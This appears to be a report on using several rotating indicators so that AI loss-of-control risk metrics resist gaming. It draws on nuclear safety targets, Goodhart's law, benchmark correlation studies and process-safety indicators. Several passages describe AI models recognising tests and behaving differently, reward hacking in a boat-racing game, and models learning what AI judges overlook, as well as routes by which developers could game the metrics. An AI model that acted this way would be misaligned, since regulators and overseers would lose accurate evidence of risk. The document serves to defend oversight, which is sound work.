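# Using several changing indicators to keep AI risk metrics from being gamed

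## What a surrogate risk metric is and how it gets gamed

A surrogate risk metric is a quantity measured in place of a harm that is too rare, too late or too severe to measure directly. Nuclear regulators have used such metrics since the 1980s. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use them for several dangers, including loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Evaluators cannot estimate how often this happens by waiting for cases and counting them, so they measure proxies such as a model's success at copying itself to another computer, or the share of planted sabotage attempts that a monitoring system catches.

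Any surrogate risk metric can improve while the risk stays the same. Gaming means improving the measured value without lowering the risk, and a manipulation route is a specific way of doing so. When evaluators use several surrogates together to judge one risk, each surrogate is called an indicator.

### Core damage as the model case

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for power reactors, with two supporting numerical health objectives (Travers, 2000, *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*). For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from other accidents that Americans generally face. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of its risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

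Inspectors cannot verify either objective by counting deaths, because extra cancers on that scale could not be distinguished from ordinary ones, and a prompt death would mean that the accident had already happened. Engineers therefore calculate the frequency of an earlier event, severe damage to the reactor core. They start from an initial problem, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power, and trace which safety systems would then have to fail for the core to overheat. They assign a probability to each failure and add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage. The sum is the core damage frequency, and the NRC's subsidiary target for it is less than 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. A second surrogate, the large early release frequency, covers only accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, and its target is 1 in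 100,000. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, describes core damage as the surrogate for delayed cancer deaths and large early release as the surrogate for prompt deaths.

One multiplication connects the two targets. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, recounts how the commission's advisory committee paired the core damage target with a chance of at most 0.1 that the containment building fails once core damage has occurred:

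10⁻⁴ core damage events per reactor-year × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ releases per reactor-year

The NRC staff tried until 1993 to define a "large release" that would fit a target of 1 in 1,000,000, but gave up after concluding that any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. Meanwhile, the advisory committee had set tests for a lower-level target. Among other things, the target should be consistent with the level above, simplify that level, make sense to the public, and not be so conservative that it amounts to a new policy. In 2000, Travers similarly advised the commission to keep the 1-in-10,000 figure as a subsidiary aim, because as a fundamental goal it could be more restrictive than the health objectives for most plants.

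Even this surrogate has gaps. The goals cover only health, though NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that land contamination can be a major harm, as it was after Chernobyl. According to the NRC history, the advisory committee complained in 1987 that the calculations rested mainly on system design and left out how well people run the plant. A badly run plant could therefore have an excellent core damage frequency on paper.

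*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies the nuclear method to AI and lists what makes this harder. Engineers can split a power grid into parts with known failure rates, but nobody can do that with a neural network. There is also little failure history, and an AI system can find failure paths that its assessors did not map. The paper therefore uses coarse bands of likelihood, such as orders of magnitude, instead of point estimates. An AI system may also behave differently when it is being assessed, which a reactor core does not do, and this difference matters most for gaming.

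### Risk indicators and control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes two kinds of surrogate for AI. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for a risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as the number of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) per month. Each indicator has a threshold, and the thresholds are paired so that if a model reaches a certain capability, its safeguards must reach a certain strength. The framework also has an overarching risk tolerance, which is the level of risk that society is willing to accept.

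Any two of capability, safeguard strength and risk tolerance determine the third. Let R(k, c) be the yearly risk that a risk model predicts for a system of capability k under safeguards of strength c, and let T be the tolerance. The control threshold is the smallest c for which R(k, c) ≤ T. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain security level 3 on a published scale to keep the yearly chance of roughly $500 million in economic damage below 1%. A developer that cannot reach the required control level must pause development until it can.

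The approach depends on R. Campos and colleagues propose that experts estimate it step by step. For example, experts might be asked which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rises by ten percentage points. They concede that such links are hard to establish with current methods.

The pairing also makes it fairly easy to see how a developer could benefit from gaming. A falsely low capability score never triggers the duty to strengthen safeguards, and a falsely good safeguard score makes that duty look fulfilled. A developer that chooses its own risk tolerance and risk model can also report both scores accurately and move the threshold instead.

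Companies have adopted only parts of this scheme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria derived from Campos and colleagues. The median score was 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, which covers tolerances, both kinds of indicator and their thresholds, the median was 17% and the highest score was OpenAI's 28%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Without a value for T, an outsider cannot tell whether a given pair of thresholds is strict enough. Companies can also remove thresholds. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version of August 2025, and its Grok 4 model exceeds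 the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

These scores are based on published documents, and a company may do more or less than it has published. The raters worked at SaferAI, which also produced the standard they used and helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. They rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### Goodhart, Campbell and four mechanisms

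In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He was describing a correlation that stops holding when the rules change. The social scientist Donald Campbell made a related claim about people deliberately corrupting a number. He argued that the more a quantitative social indicator is used to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it monitors. Manheim (2023) notes in *Building less-flawed metrics* that the familiar wording, "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", is a later paraphrase by Keith Hoskin.

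Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. They write G for the true goal and M for the measure a regulator uses to choose among options. For AI risk, G would be a system's actual safety and M would be its safety score.

Regressional failure comes from noise, so it affects every inexact measure. If a model's score M is its true safety G plus noise, then selecting for high M also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. If true safety and noise are independent, normally distributed and of equal variance, then on average half of any lead over the mean score is luck. A developer that tests twenty versions of a model and releases the top scorer will, on average, release a model less safe than its score suggests.

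Extremal failure happens when selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. The assumed relation may have been too simple, or conditions may change past some point, as when a wind gauge under-reads above its design speed. A low rate of misbehaviour in tests may indicate safety in models too weak to recognise a test, but may indicate much less in models that can recognise one.

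In causal failure, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between M and G. The regulator may act on a shared cause of M and G, on a step between them, or on M itself. If careful developers happen to report many near misses, and a regulator then orders every developer to file more reports, the number of reports stops indicating care.

Adversarial failure needs a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant model one version with two equations:

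M_R = G_R + X (the regulator's measure)

M_A = G_A · X (the agent's measure)

Here X is anything that raises the regulator's measure without serving the regulator's goal; in an AI test it could be familiarity with the questions. If X averages zero, the agent's measure has no correlation with the agent's goal across all possible cases. But if the regulator keeps only the high scorers, X is high in most of the cases that remain, and the correlation among them turns positive, so the regulator's selection serves the agent's goal. A developer that knows which dangerous-capability tasks will trigger a threshold could train its model to fail exactly those tasks.

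Regressional and extremal failures can happen without dishonesty. A gap between score and outcome is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and penalties alone will not close it.

### Gaming by the developer and gaming by the model

The report's definition of gaming covers both AI developers and the models themselves. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) uses the Volkswagen scandal to distinguish the two. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance while the test ran. An AI developer could do the same on purpose, but a model, unlike a car, can also come to behave differently under test conditions without anyone asking for it.

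An AI system can game a metric without being told to. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on legal rules that rely on proxies, gives an example from 2016. Researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would come from finishing quickly. Instead, the system learned to drive in tight circles, repeatedly collecting the same bonuses while crashing into other boats.

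A model does not ordinarily retrain itself during a test, so the Issues in Science and Technology article goes too far, if taken literally, when it claims that models absorb the lessons of a test while taking it. There is better evidence that models adapt to tests indirectly. Test questions leak into training data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the training set. Developers also use the last round of scores to choose the next round of training. And the article cites direct evidence that frontier models can recognise that they are being evaluated, and even what the evaluation is for.

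Which defences can work depends on whether the developer or the model is gaming the indicator. Fines and audits give a developer a reason to stop, but they have no direct effect on a model. Keeping the indicator secret from the developer prevents the developer from training against it, but the model still sees each question when it answers and may recognise from the question's form that it is a test. A developer can also cause a model to game an indicator without intending to, because a model trained hard on a published indicator can learn to pass it and little else.

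### The remedies on offer

Manheim catalogues ways to build measures that resist gaming, each with a price. Six of them bear on AI risk.

| Remedy | How it hinders gaming | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification | Evaluators use several measures, so a false gain on one is not enough | Added complexity; designers must work out how each new measure can fail |
| Aggregation | Evaluators combine measures that call for different behaviour and so pull against each other | The combination can become incoherent and hide what is happening in its parts |
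| Secrecy | People cannot aim at a measure they do not know | Less trust; people work out the measure over time |
| Choice after the fact | Evaluators pick the measure once all actions are complete | Late feedback; room for arbitrary or corrupt choices |
| Randomisation | Chance sets the measures or their weights, so gaming pays less on average | Incentives fit the goal less closely; the result can seem unfair |
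| Limited maximisation | People must meet a fixed standard and gain nothing by exceeding it | Complacency once they reach the standard; a limit can turn into a target |

Adding more measures may achieve nothing if people can exploit all of them in the same way. Manheim gives the example of a school that tests more subjects to get a fuller picture of learning, which doesn't help if the pupils cheat on tests. Similarly, five safety benchmarks would be no better than one if a model behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark. Measures with correlated scores also waste some of the effort because they partly overlap.

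Manheim recommends secrecy for measures that evaluators use once and then change, as examiners write a new exam each year. If an evaluator chooses a measure after the fact, others may suspect that it picked whichever one gave the answer it wanted. To avoid this, an uninvolved third party can make the choice, or the evaluator can commit beforehand to a random procedure, so that nobody can predict or control the choice. Economists who study random reward schemes have formally analyzed whether the uncertainty is worth the weaker incentive.

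The scheme that Campos and colleagues propose already limits maximisation, because a threshold depends only on whether a score is above or below a line. This relieves the pressure on developers far from the line but concentrates it on those close to it. Manheim gives the example of airline crews' hours, where airlines came to schedule towards the legal maximum. Developers could similarly aim to land just below a capability threshold.

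Manheim argues from cases in schools, companies and science. The catalogue of remedies gives no estimate of how much gaming any of them prevents, so it is better read as a list of candidates than as a ranking.

The proposal in Issues in Science and Technology applies two ideas to AI. The first, metrics pluralism, uses several measures that constrain one another, each covering one dimension of a system, with no single overall score. A hiring system, for example, would be measured separately on accuracy, equal selection rates across groups, and stability across different sets of applicants. The second is a sunset clause, under which every major evaluation framework would lapse unless someone periodically shows that it still measures what it is meant to measure. Reviewers would look for scores that abruptly saturate, shrinking differences between the top systems, test gains without matching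 improvements in actual use, and test material leaking into training data.

Measuring accuracy, fairness and stability separately, as the article's pluralism requires, prevents a good result on one from hiding a bad result on another. But it does not make any of the three harder to fake. For that, an evaluator needs several indicators of the same risk that have to be manipulated in different ways. The article's other model, a report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026, sorts the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories, from security to large-scale social effects. A regulator that used only one indicator for each category would be as easy to deceive about security as before.

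The proposal is also in tension with the view of Campos and colleagues, who see it as an advantage that control indicators summarise the effect of combined safeguards in a single number. A single number makes the if-then rule easy to apply, but it also gives a developer only one measure to improve.

### What the law asks for now

Stelling and colleagues describe the two legal regimes that refer to company frameworks. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risk. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

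That outline includes no duty to judge one risk by several indicators or to rotate them (retire old ones and bring in new ones), though the full text of the law might. Because SB-53's fines attach to a company's own framework, a company could be fined for failing to rotate its indicators only if its framework firmly promised to do so.

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires serious-incident reporting and surveillance of products on the market, in addition to assessment before sale. Issues in Science and Technology calls this progress but objects that the Act doesn't specify what institutions should do when the monitoring itself becomes predictable or only weakly connected to what it tracks. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* raises a similar concern about legal rules. It examines proxies such as compute thresholds, which subject a model to a rule based on how much computation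 was used to train it. It suggests using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and updating them quickly, and writing a rule's purpose into its text so that a court or regulator can tell when the proxy no longer serves that purpose.

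## Choosing indicators that cannot all be gamed in the same way

From here on, the example is an invented AI developer that runs thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), some for its own staff and some for customers. A regulator collects six indicators to judge one risk, loss of control over these agents.

| No. | Indicator | Short name | Better when | Source of the data |
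|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score on a suite of dangerous autonomous tasks | Task score | Lower | Evaluators' tests |
| 2 | Rate of unauthorised actions in staged tests | Test violations | Lower | Evaluators' tests |
| 3 | Share of agent activity monitored | Monitoring share | Higher | Developer's logs |
| 4 | Time to halt an agent in drills | Halt time | Lower | Developer's drill reports |
| 5 | Confirmed unauthorised actions per million agent-hours in real use | Incident rate | Lower | Developer's incident records |
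| 6 | Overdue security findings | Overdue findings | Lower | Developer's list of open problems |

An unauthorised action is anything an agent does beyond its permissions, such as logging in with a password that nobody gave it. The six indicators look varied, but the regulator still needs to know how much their information overlaps and how many of them a single method of manipulation could falsify.

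### Counting correlated indicators

Two indicators that always rise and fall together carry about as much information as one. More generally, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of sources with correlated errors is only as informative as a smaller number of independent sources, and that the upper bounds on that number tend to be "remarkably low".

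In the simplest case, all n indicators have errors of the same variance σ², and the errors of every pair correlate at r. The average of the n indicators then has an error variance of

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The term (n − 1)r is there because each indicator shares part of its error with the n − 1 others, and averaging cannot cancel the shared part. An average of m fully independent indicators would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of indicators:

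effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Two indicators with a correlation of r = 0.89 count as 2/1.89, or about 1.06, independent indicators. Eight with r = 0.5 between each pair count as 8/4.5, or about 1.8. As the number of indicators grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r.

| Average correlation r | 2 indicators | 6 indicators | 20 indicators | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
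| 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

A regulator with six indicators whose average correlation is 0.5 would gain almost nothing from adding fourteen more of the same kind. Replacing some of the original six so that the average correlation falls to 0.2 would nearly double the effective number of indicators without increasing the total.

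The best measurements of this effect in AI come from research on AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. Researchers can measure how far the judges' errors correlate by comparing their verdicts with reference answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

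Using judges from different model families helps a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling with 21 judge configurations, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. The 21 together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Even if every judge came from a different family, a correlation of 0.34 would cap the panel at the equivalent of 2.9. *RoPoLL* (2026) applies the same ceiling to a pool of thirteen judges and gets about 2.0 on two datasets and about 1.4 on a third, where GPT-4 had written the reference labels.

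The hypothetical developer could have this problem without noticing. If it uses similar AI judges to identify unauthorised actions in staged tests and in real use, the judges will miss the same kinds of action in both. Test violations and the incident rate would then share errors, even though they describe different settings.

Evaluators can't check most risk indicators against a correct answer, because nobody knows a model's true risk. They can only see how strongly the indicators' scores correlate. Two accurate indicators of the same risk should correlate, because the risk differs between models, so a high correlation doesn't prove that they share errors. But it does mean that adding the second indicator does little to help evaluators tell models apart.

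### Eight safety benchmarks, two or three qualities

The largest study of such overlap among safety benchmarks, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), tested 192 language models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. Most of the benchmarks consist of harmful requests that the model should refuse. OR-Bench-Hard instead consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores well by answering them. TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true.

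Raw pass rates treat every question alike, so the researchers used item response theory, a method from human testing. It gives the probability that a model passes a question as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. (The fitted equation also reveals improbable patterns of answers, which can help to detect cheating.) They fitted it to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability scores. For the 134 models with a valid score on every question, they then ran a factor analysis, a search for a few underlying qualities that could reproduce the correlations among the eight abilities.

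A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly, while two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, so by the formula they count as only 1.06 benchmarks. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

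The study gives average correlations for several groups of benchmarks. The last column below applies the effective-number formula to them.

| Group | Benchmarks | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with the last one reversed | 3 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| The same three as originally scored | 3 | −0.18 | 4.7 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 2 | 0.58 | 1.3 |
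| TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | 2 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Five benchmarks of harmful requests | 5 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| All eight as originally scored | 8 | 0.10 | 4.7 |

In the second row, three benchmarks appear to count as 4.7, which is absurd because the count can't exceed three. The negative correlations cancel the positive one, so the average makes the benchmarks look independent when they are strongly dependent. The 4.7 for all eight is too high for the same reason. Anyone who uses the formula should first reverse scales where needed, so that higher scores are either better on every indicator or worse on every indicator, and should prefer factor analysis when some pairs correlate much more strongly than others.

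OR-Bench-Hard also shows why a regulator shouldn't drop an indicator just because it is predictable from the others. A developer can easily raise its model's scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by making the model refuse nearly everything, but the model's score on OR-Bench-Hard would then collapse. Among ordinary models, the three benchmarks provide little more information than one, but together they are much harder to game than HarmBench alone.

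The evidence for a third factor is weaker than for the first two. One version of the standard test for the number of factors supported only two, and when the researchers fitted the individual questions directly, one of their criteria also supported two. They treat "at least two" as the safe conclusion. The third factor rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only benchmarks in the suite that grade answers by matching text strings, so some of the correlation between them may come from the grading method.

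None of the eight benchmarks covers what agents do over long tasks, or how well a company monitors and halts them. The study therefore gives no correlations for the six indicators in the example, and a regulator would struggle to estimate them. With twelve developers, an observed correlation of 0.5 between two indicators has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.83 under the usual assumptions. The six indicators would count as 1.2 independent indicators if every pair correlated at 0.83, and as six if no pair correlated. Data on many models from each developer would narrow the range, but only for indicators that evaluators can measure separately for each model.

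Removing overlap saves money. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered their three abilities with three fixed tests of 25 questions each, under 2% of the full suite. For contextual harm, though, the chosen questions barely beat a random selection. A regulator could spend the savings on indicators of a different kind. But a developer can train against 25 fixed questions more easily than against thousands, so publishing such a short test would make gaming easier.

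### Independent errors can become shared ones

Correlations describe how indicators behaved in the past, when perhaps nobody was gaming them. Suppose the errors of indicators 3 to 6 are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 on a common scale. The four then count as four independent indicators, and averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.5. If the developer starts leaving its failures out of its records and this improves all four values by 3, the average also improves by 3, because averaging reduces only errors that differ between indicators. The average is then six standard deviations from the truth, but it looks very precise because so little noise remains.

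If one in ten developers did this, the shared part of the error would have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 0.81 across developers. The correlation would be 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45, and the four indicators would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. A regulator that had estimated the correlation using only honest developers would have found zero.

Manheim's warning about adding measures that people can all exploit in the same way is aimed at this problem, and correlations alone cannot reveal it in advance. The regulator has to work out by reasoning which manipulation routes exist and which indicators each of them touches. For the invented developer, the result might look like this:

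| Manipulation route | 1 Task score | 2 Test violations | 3 Monitoring share | 4 Halt time | 5 Incident rate | 6 Overdue findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises tests and behaves differently in them | ● | ● | | | | |
| The developer trains the model on the test material | ● | ● | | | | |
| The developer keeps selective records | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| The developer defines "unauthorised" narrowly | | ● | | | ● | |
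| The model learns what a shared AI judge overlooks | | ● | | | ● | |
| The developer runs many harmless, fully monitored agents | | | ● | | ● | |
| Staff rehearse for announced drills | | | | ● | | |
| Managers postpone the deadlines for fixing problems | | | | | | ● |

Each row shows which indicators one route can distort. Selective record-keeping can distort four because the developer's own staff write the records behind all of them. Staff can leave unmonitored agents out of the total, discard slow drills, fail to confirm incidents, or close findings early. Running extra harmless agents requires no false records. It raises the monitored share of activity, and it lowers the incident rate by adding agent-hours to the denominator.

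Two ways of gaming are enough to affect all six indicators. If the model recognises tests and the developer keeps selective records, every value the regulator sees may be false, even if the developer and the model have no agreement. This is true even if the effective number of indicators is as high as six.

The table assumes that drills halt an agent from outside, by cutting off its access to computers. If a drill instead relied on the agent obeying an instruction to stop, a model that recognised the drill could obey only during drills, and the first row would also include halt time. The routes also differ in how risky they are for the developer, since an employee may report falsified records, whereas a narrow definition can be legal. The number of routes therefore gives only a rough idea of how hard the whole set would be to game.

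The simplest way to improve the table is to change who produces the data. If an outside team times the drills and customers report unauthorised actions directly to the regulator, selective record-keeping can distort only the monitoring share and overdue findings. The developer and its model would then need at least four methods to falsify all six indicators, for example test recognition, selective records, rehearsed drills and extra harmless agents. The indicators stay the same, and the correlations between them among honest developers may too. The drawbacks are the outside team's fees and uneven reporting, because some customers report more carefully than others.

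### When one error is very large

Averaging indicators may not protect the regulator from a single badly wrong value, even if no two of them can be manipulated in the same way. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ, and examines what happens to G when someone keeps only the options with the highest M.

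The answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. If G and ξ are both normally distributed, extreme errors are very rare. As selection on M gets stricter, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers falls towards zero, but so slowly that M remains useful even under strict selection. If ξ is heavy-tailed, as in a power law, extreme errors are much more common. When ξ follows a power law and G has an upper limit, the very highest scorers score so high mostly because of large errors. In one of the paper's numerical examples, stricter selection on M first raises the expected value of G, then lowers it to what it would have been without any selection.

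El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how strictly one can safely select. If M and G correlate at ρ overall, it may be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of the candidates than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

For ρ = 0.9 this is nearly half of the candidates, and for ρ = 0.99 it is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit depends on particular assumptions about the distributions, and in another power-law case the harm begins only under far stricter selection.

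Combining several measures is one of the remedies they discuss. If n measures have independent errors of equal size, the standard deviation of their average is smaller by a factor of √n. But the average remains as heavy-tailed as its most heavy-tailed part. Consider six indicators with normal errors. The chance that one of them errs upwards by more than three standard deviations is about 1 in 740, and the chance that their average errs by that same amount is about 1 in 10 trillion. Now let the chance of an error above x fall in proportion to x^−2.5, as in the paper's example. The average can then exceed a large x because a single indicator errs by 6x, and this happens with a probability of roughly

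6 × (6x)^−2.5 = x^−2.5 / 14.7

Averaging six indicators makes a very large error about fifteen times rarer, but would make it billions of times rarer if the errors were normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead suggest robust statistics, which limit how far one extreme value can move the result.

Gaming could well produce errors like this, small for most developers and enormous for a few. A developer that stops logging a whole class of agents can report an incident rate near zero whatever those agents do. But each of the six indicators has a best possible value, either zero or 100%, which limits how much a false report can improve an average, so the power-law results don't apply literally.

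That protection is weakest for the most dangerous developers. Their true values are furthest from a perfect score, so they have the most room to falsify. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme mathematical version of this, in which the error has the heaviest tail where the goal is worst. Selecting more strictly on M then lowers the expected value of the goal without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

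*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies more generally what happens when the error depends on the goal. With normal distributions, selecting for a high M still raises G as long as the goal varies more than the error. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where G is small, and selection drives G towards its minimum of zero. For one setting of the example, doubling the score that candidates must exceed cuts the expected value of G to about a quarter. Surprisingly, the decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a regulator can't judge the danger from the tail alone and also needs to know whether the worst performers have the largest errors.

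Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures the errors of a real safety indicator. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave combining several proxies to future work. For now, the practical lesson is to consider how wrong each indicator could be in the worst case, as well as how noisy it usually is.

### Deciding whether to admit an indicator

Manheim's process for designing metrics can be extended with these checks into a procedure for admitting a new indicator:

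1. State how a change in the risk would change the indicator. Manheim warns that a quantity is often chosen because the data are easy to get, which is rarely a sign of importance.
2. Before adopting the indicator, ask people who know the developer's work how they would fake a good value. Manheim calls this pre-gaming. Add the candidate to the table as a new column, and any new routes as new rows.
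3. Find out who produces the raw data, and whether someone with no stake in the result could do so instead.
4. Work out the smallest number of routes that would now falsify the whole set. The strongest reason to admit a candidate is that this number rises.
5. Check that the candidate still separates one model or developer from another.
6. Estimate its correlation with the existing indicators, after turning them all the same way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend testing whether a new benchmark measures anything that the suite does not already capture.
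7. Estimate the largest false improvement that a developer could report, and fix the scale so that this one value cannot outweigh the others.
8. Set a date for reviewing the indicator, and name the events that would bring the review forward.

Manheim advises restraint in adding rules against the ways of gaming a metric that pre-gaming reveals, because too many conditions end up determining how people do their work. For example, a regulator that cares about how quickly a system can be halted should not prescribe one kind of off switch, since the developer may know a faster one.

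The fifth check matters because many safety scores have reached their ceiling. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) examined six benchmarks and found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on one of them, Anthropic Red Team. Item response theory could still rank those models using the few questions that some of them failed. A regulator that looks only at raw scores would see almost no difference between them. A saturated indicator can also pass the correlation check just because its scores hardly vary, which gives them little chance to correlate with anything.

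Sometimes a candidate indicator is worth including even if it is easy to game. An unmeasured part of the risk has a weight of zero, and Manheim points out that this pushes people to neglect it. For example, the six indicators do not cover how many sensitive systems the agents can reach. Even a rough count would give the developer some reason to limit the agents' access.

Suppose the regulator can afford one more indicator and has two candidates. One is another suite of dangerous tasks, whose scores correlate at 0.89 with the existing task score. The other is a count of the agents' connections to forbidden addresses, which the cloud company that hosts the agents would provide. This count correlates at 0.8 with the incident rate. By the formula, each candidate and its closest existing indicator together count as about 1.1 indicators, so the two candidates are statistically about equally useful.

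With a second task suite, two manipulation routes would still be enough to falsify the whole set, because a model that recognises tests would falsify both suites. Neither test recognition nor selective record-keeping by the developer changes what the cloud company counts, so falsifying a set that includes this count would take at least one more route, such as moving the riskiest agents to another host. The regulator should therefore choose the cloud company's count, provided that the company does not depend on the developer for much of its income. This would treat developers unequally, since one that owns its data centres has no outside company to provide the count, and the regulator would have to place an inspector in those data centres or accept a weaker check.

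## Pairing leading indicators with lagging ones

Collecting indicators from different sources makes it harder to falsify all of them. A regulator can also choose indicators that check one another. A leading indicator measures conditions that come before harm, such as what a model can do or whether a safeguard is in place. A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened. If a leading indicator improves but the failures it is supposed to reduce continue at the same rate, the regulator has reason to doubt the leading indicator.

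A leading indicator gives warning while there is still time to act, but it depends on a theory about what causes harm, and the theory may be wrong. A lagging indicator depends less on theory because it counts actual failures. However, it shows a problem only after a failure has happened, and if failures are rare, it can stay at zero for years in a dangerous plant. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, cautions that neither kind reliably predicts the future.

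Developers would also have to game the two kinds differently. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, points out that managers can improve a measure of safety activity without lying. A manager judged on the number of people trained can shorten the course, and one judged on completed audit actions can complete them carelessly. Understating a rate of equipment failure requires at least some dishonesty. Making both halves of a pair look good is therefore usually riskier than improving the leading half alone. But people do falsify lagging indicators. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, warns that rewarding low injury rates can lead to injuries going unreported.

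### One pair for each control

The idea of pairing comes from process safety, which deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous substances. The standard British guide is HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), also known as HSG254, which the Health and Safety Executive wrote with the chemical industry. It sets a leading and a lagging indicator for each important "risk control system", such as inspection or staff training. The method works roughly as follows:

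1. Identify what could go wrong and which controls should prevent it.
2. State what each control should achieve. For inspection and maintenance, this could be that no safety-critical equipment fails through wear.
3. Choose a lagging indicator that directly shows whether the control achieved this, such as the number of these failures.
4. Find the activities that the control depends on, and choose a leading indicator for them, such as the percentage of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule.
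5. Set a tolerance for the leading indicator, beyond which senior managers must be told. The management team sets it, not the person responsible for the activity.
6. Investigate every failure and every breach of a tolerance.

HSE's worked example is a chemical storage site with 160 tanks. For each control, the site lists candidate indicators, then keeps one lagging indicator and at most two leading ones.

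HSE also explains how to interpret a disagreement between the two kinds of indicator. If the leading indicators are poor but the lagging one is satisfactory, the leading ones are probably too far removed from the control that prevents the accident. For example, a company may be counting how many recruits finish induction training when safety depends on competence at one particular task. If the leading indicators are on target and closely linked to the control, but the lagging one is poor, the control probably doesn't work.

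Both explanations depend on honest reporting. When a company benefits from good figures, a good leading indicator alongside a bad lagging one may also mean that someone is gaming the leading indicator, for instance by ticking off inspections that nobody carried out. A bad leading indicator alongside a good lagging one may mean that staff are not recording failures, or that the company has been lucky.

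A disagreement between the two indicators can't prove cheating, because an honest developer whose safeguard doesn't work can produce the same figures as a dishonest developer that neglected its safeguard. But in both cases the leading indicator overstates safety, so the regulator can stop relying on it before finding out why.

### The wrong lagging indicator at Texas City

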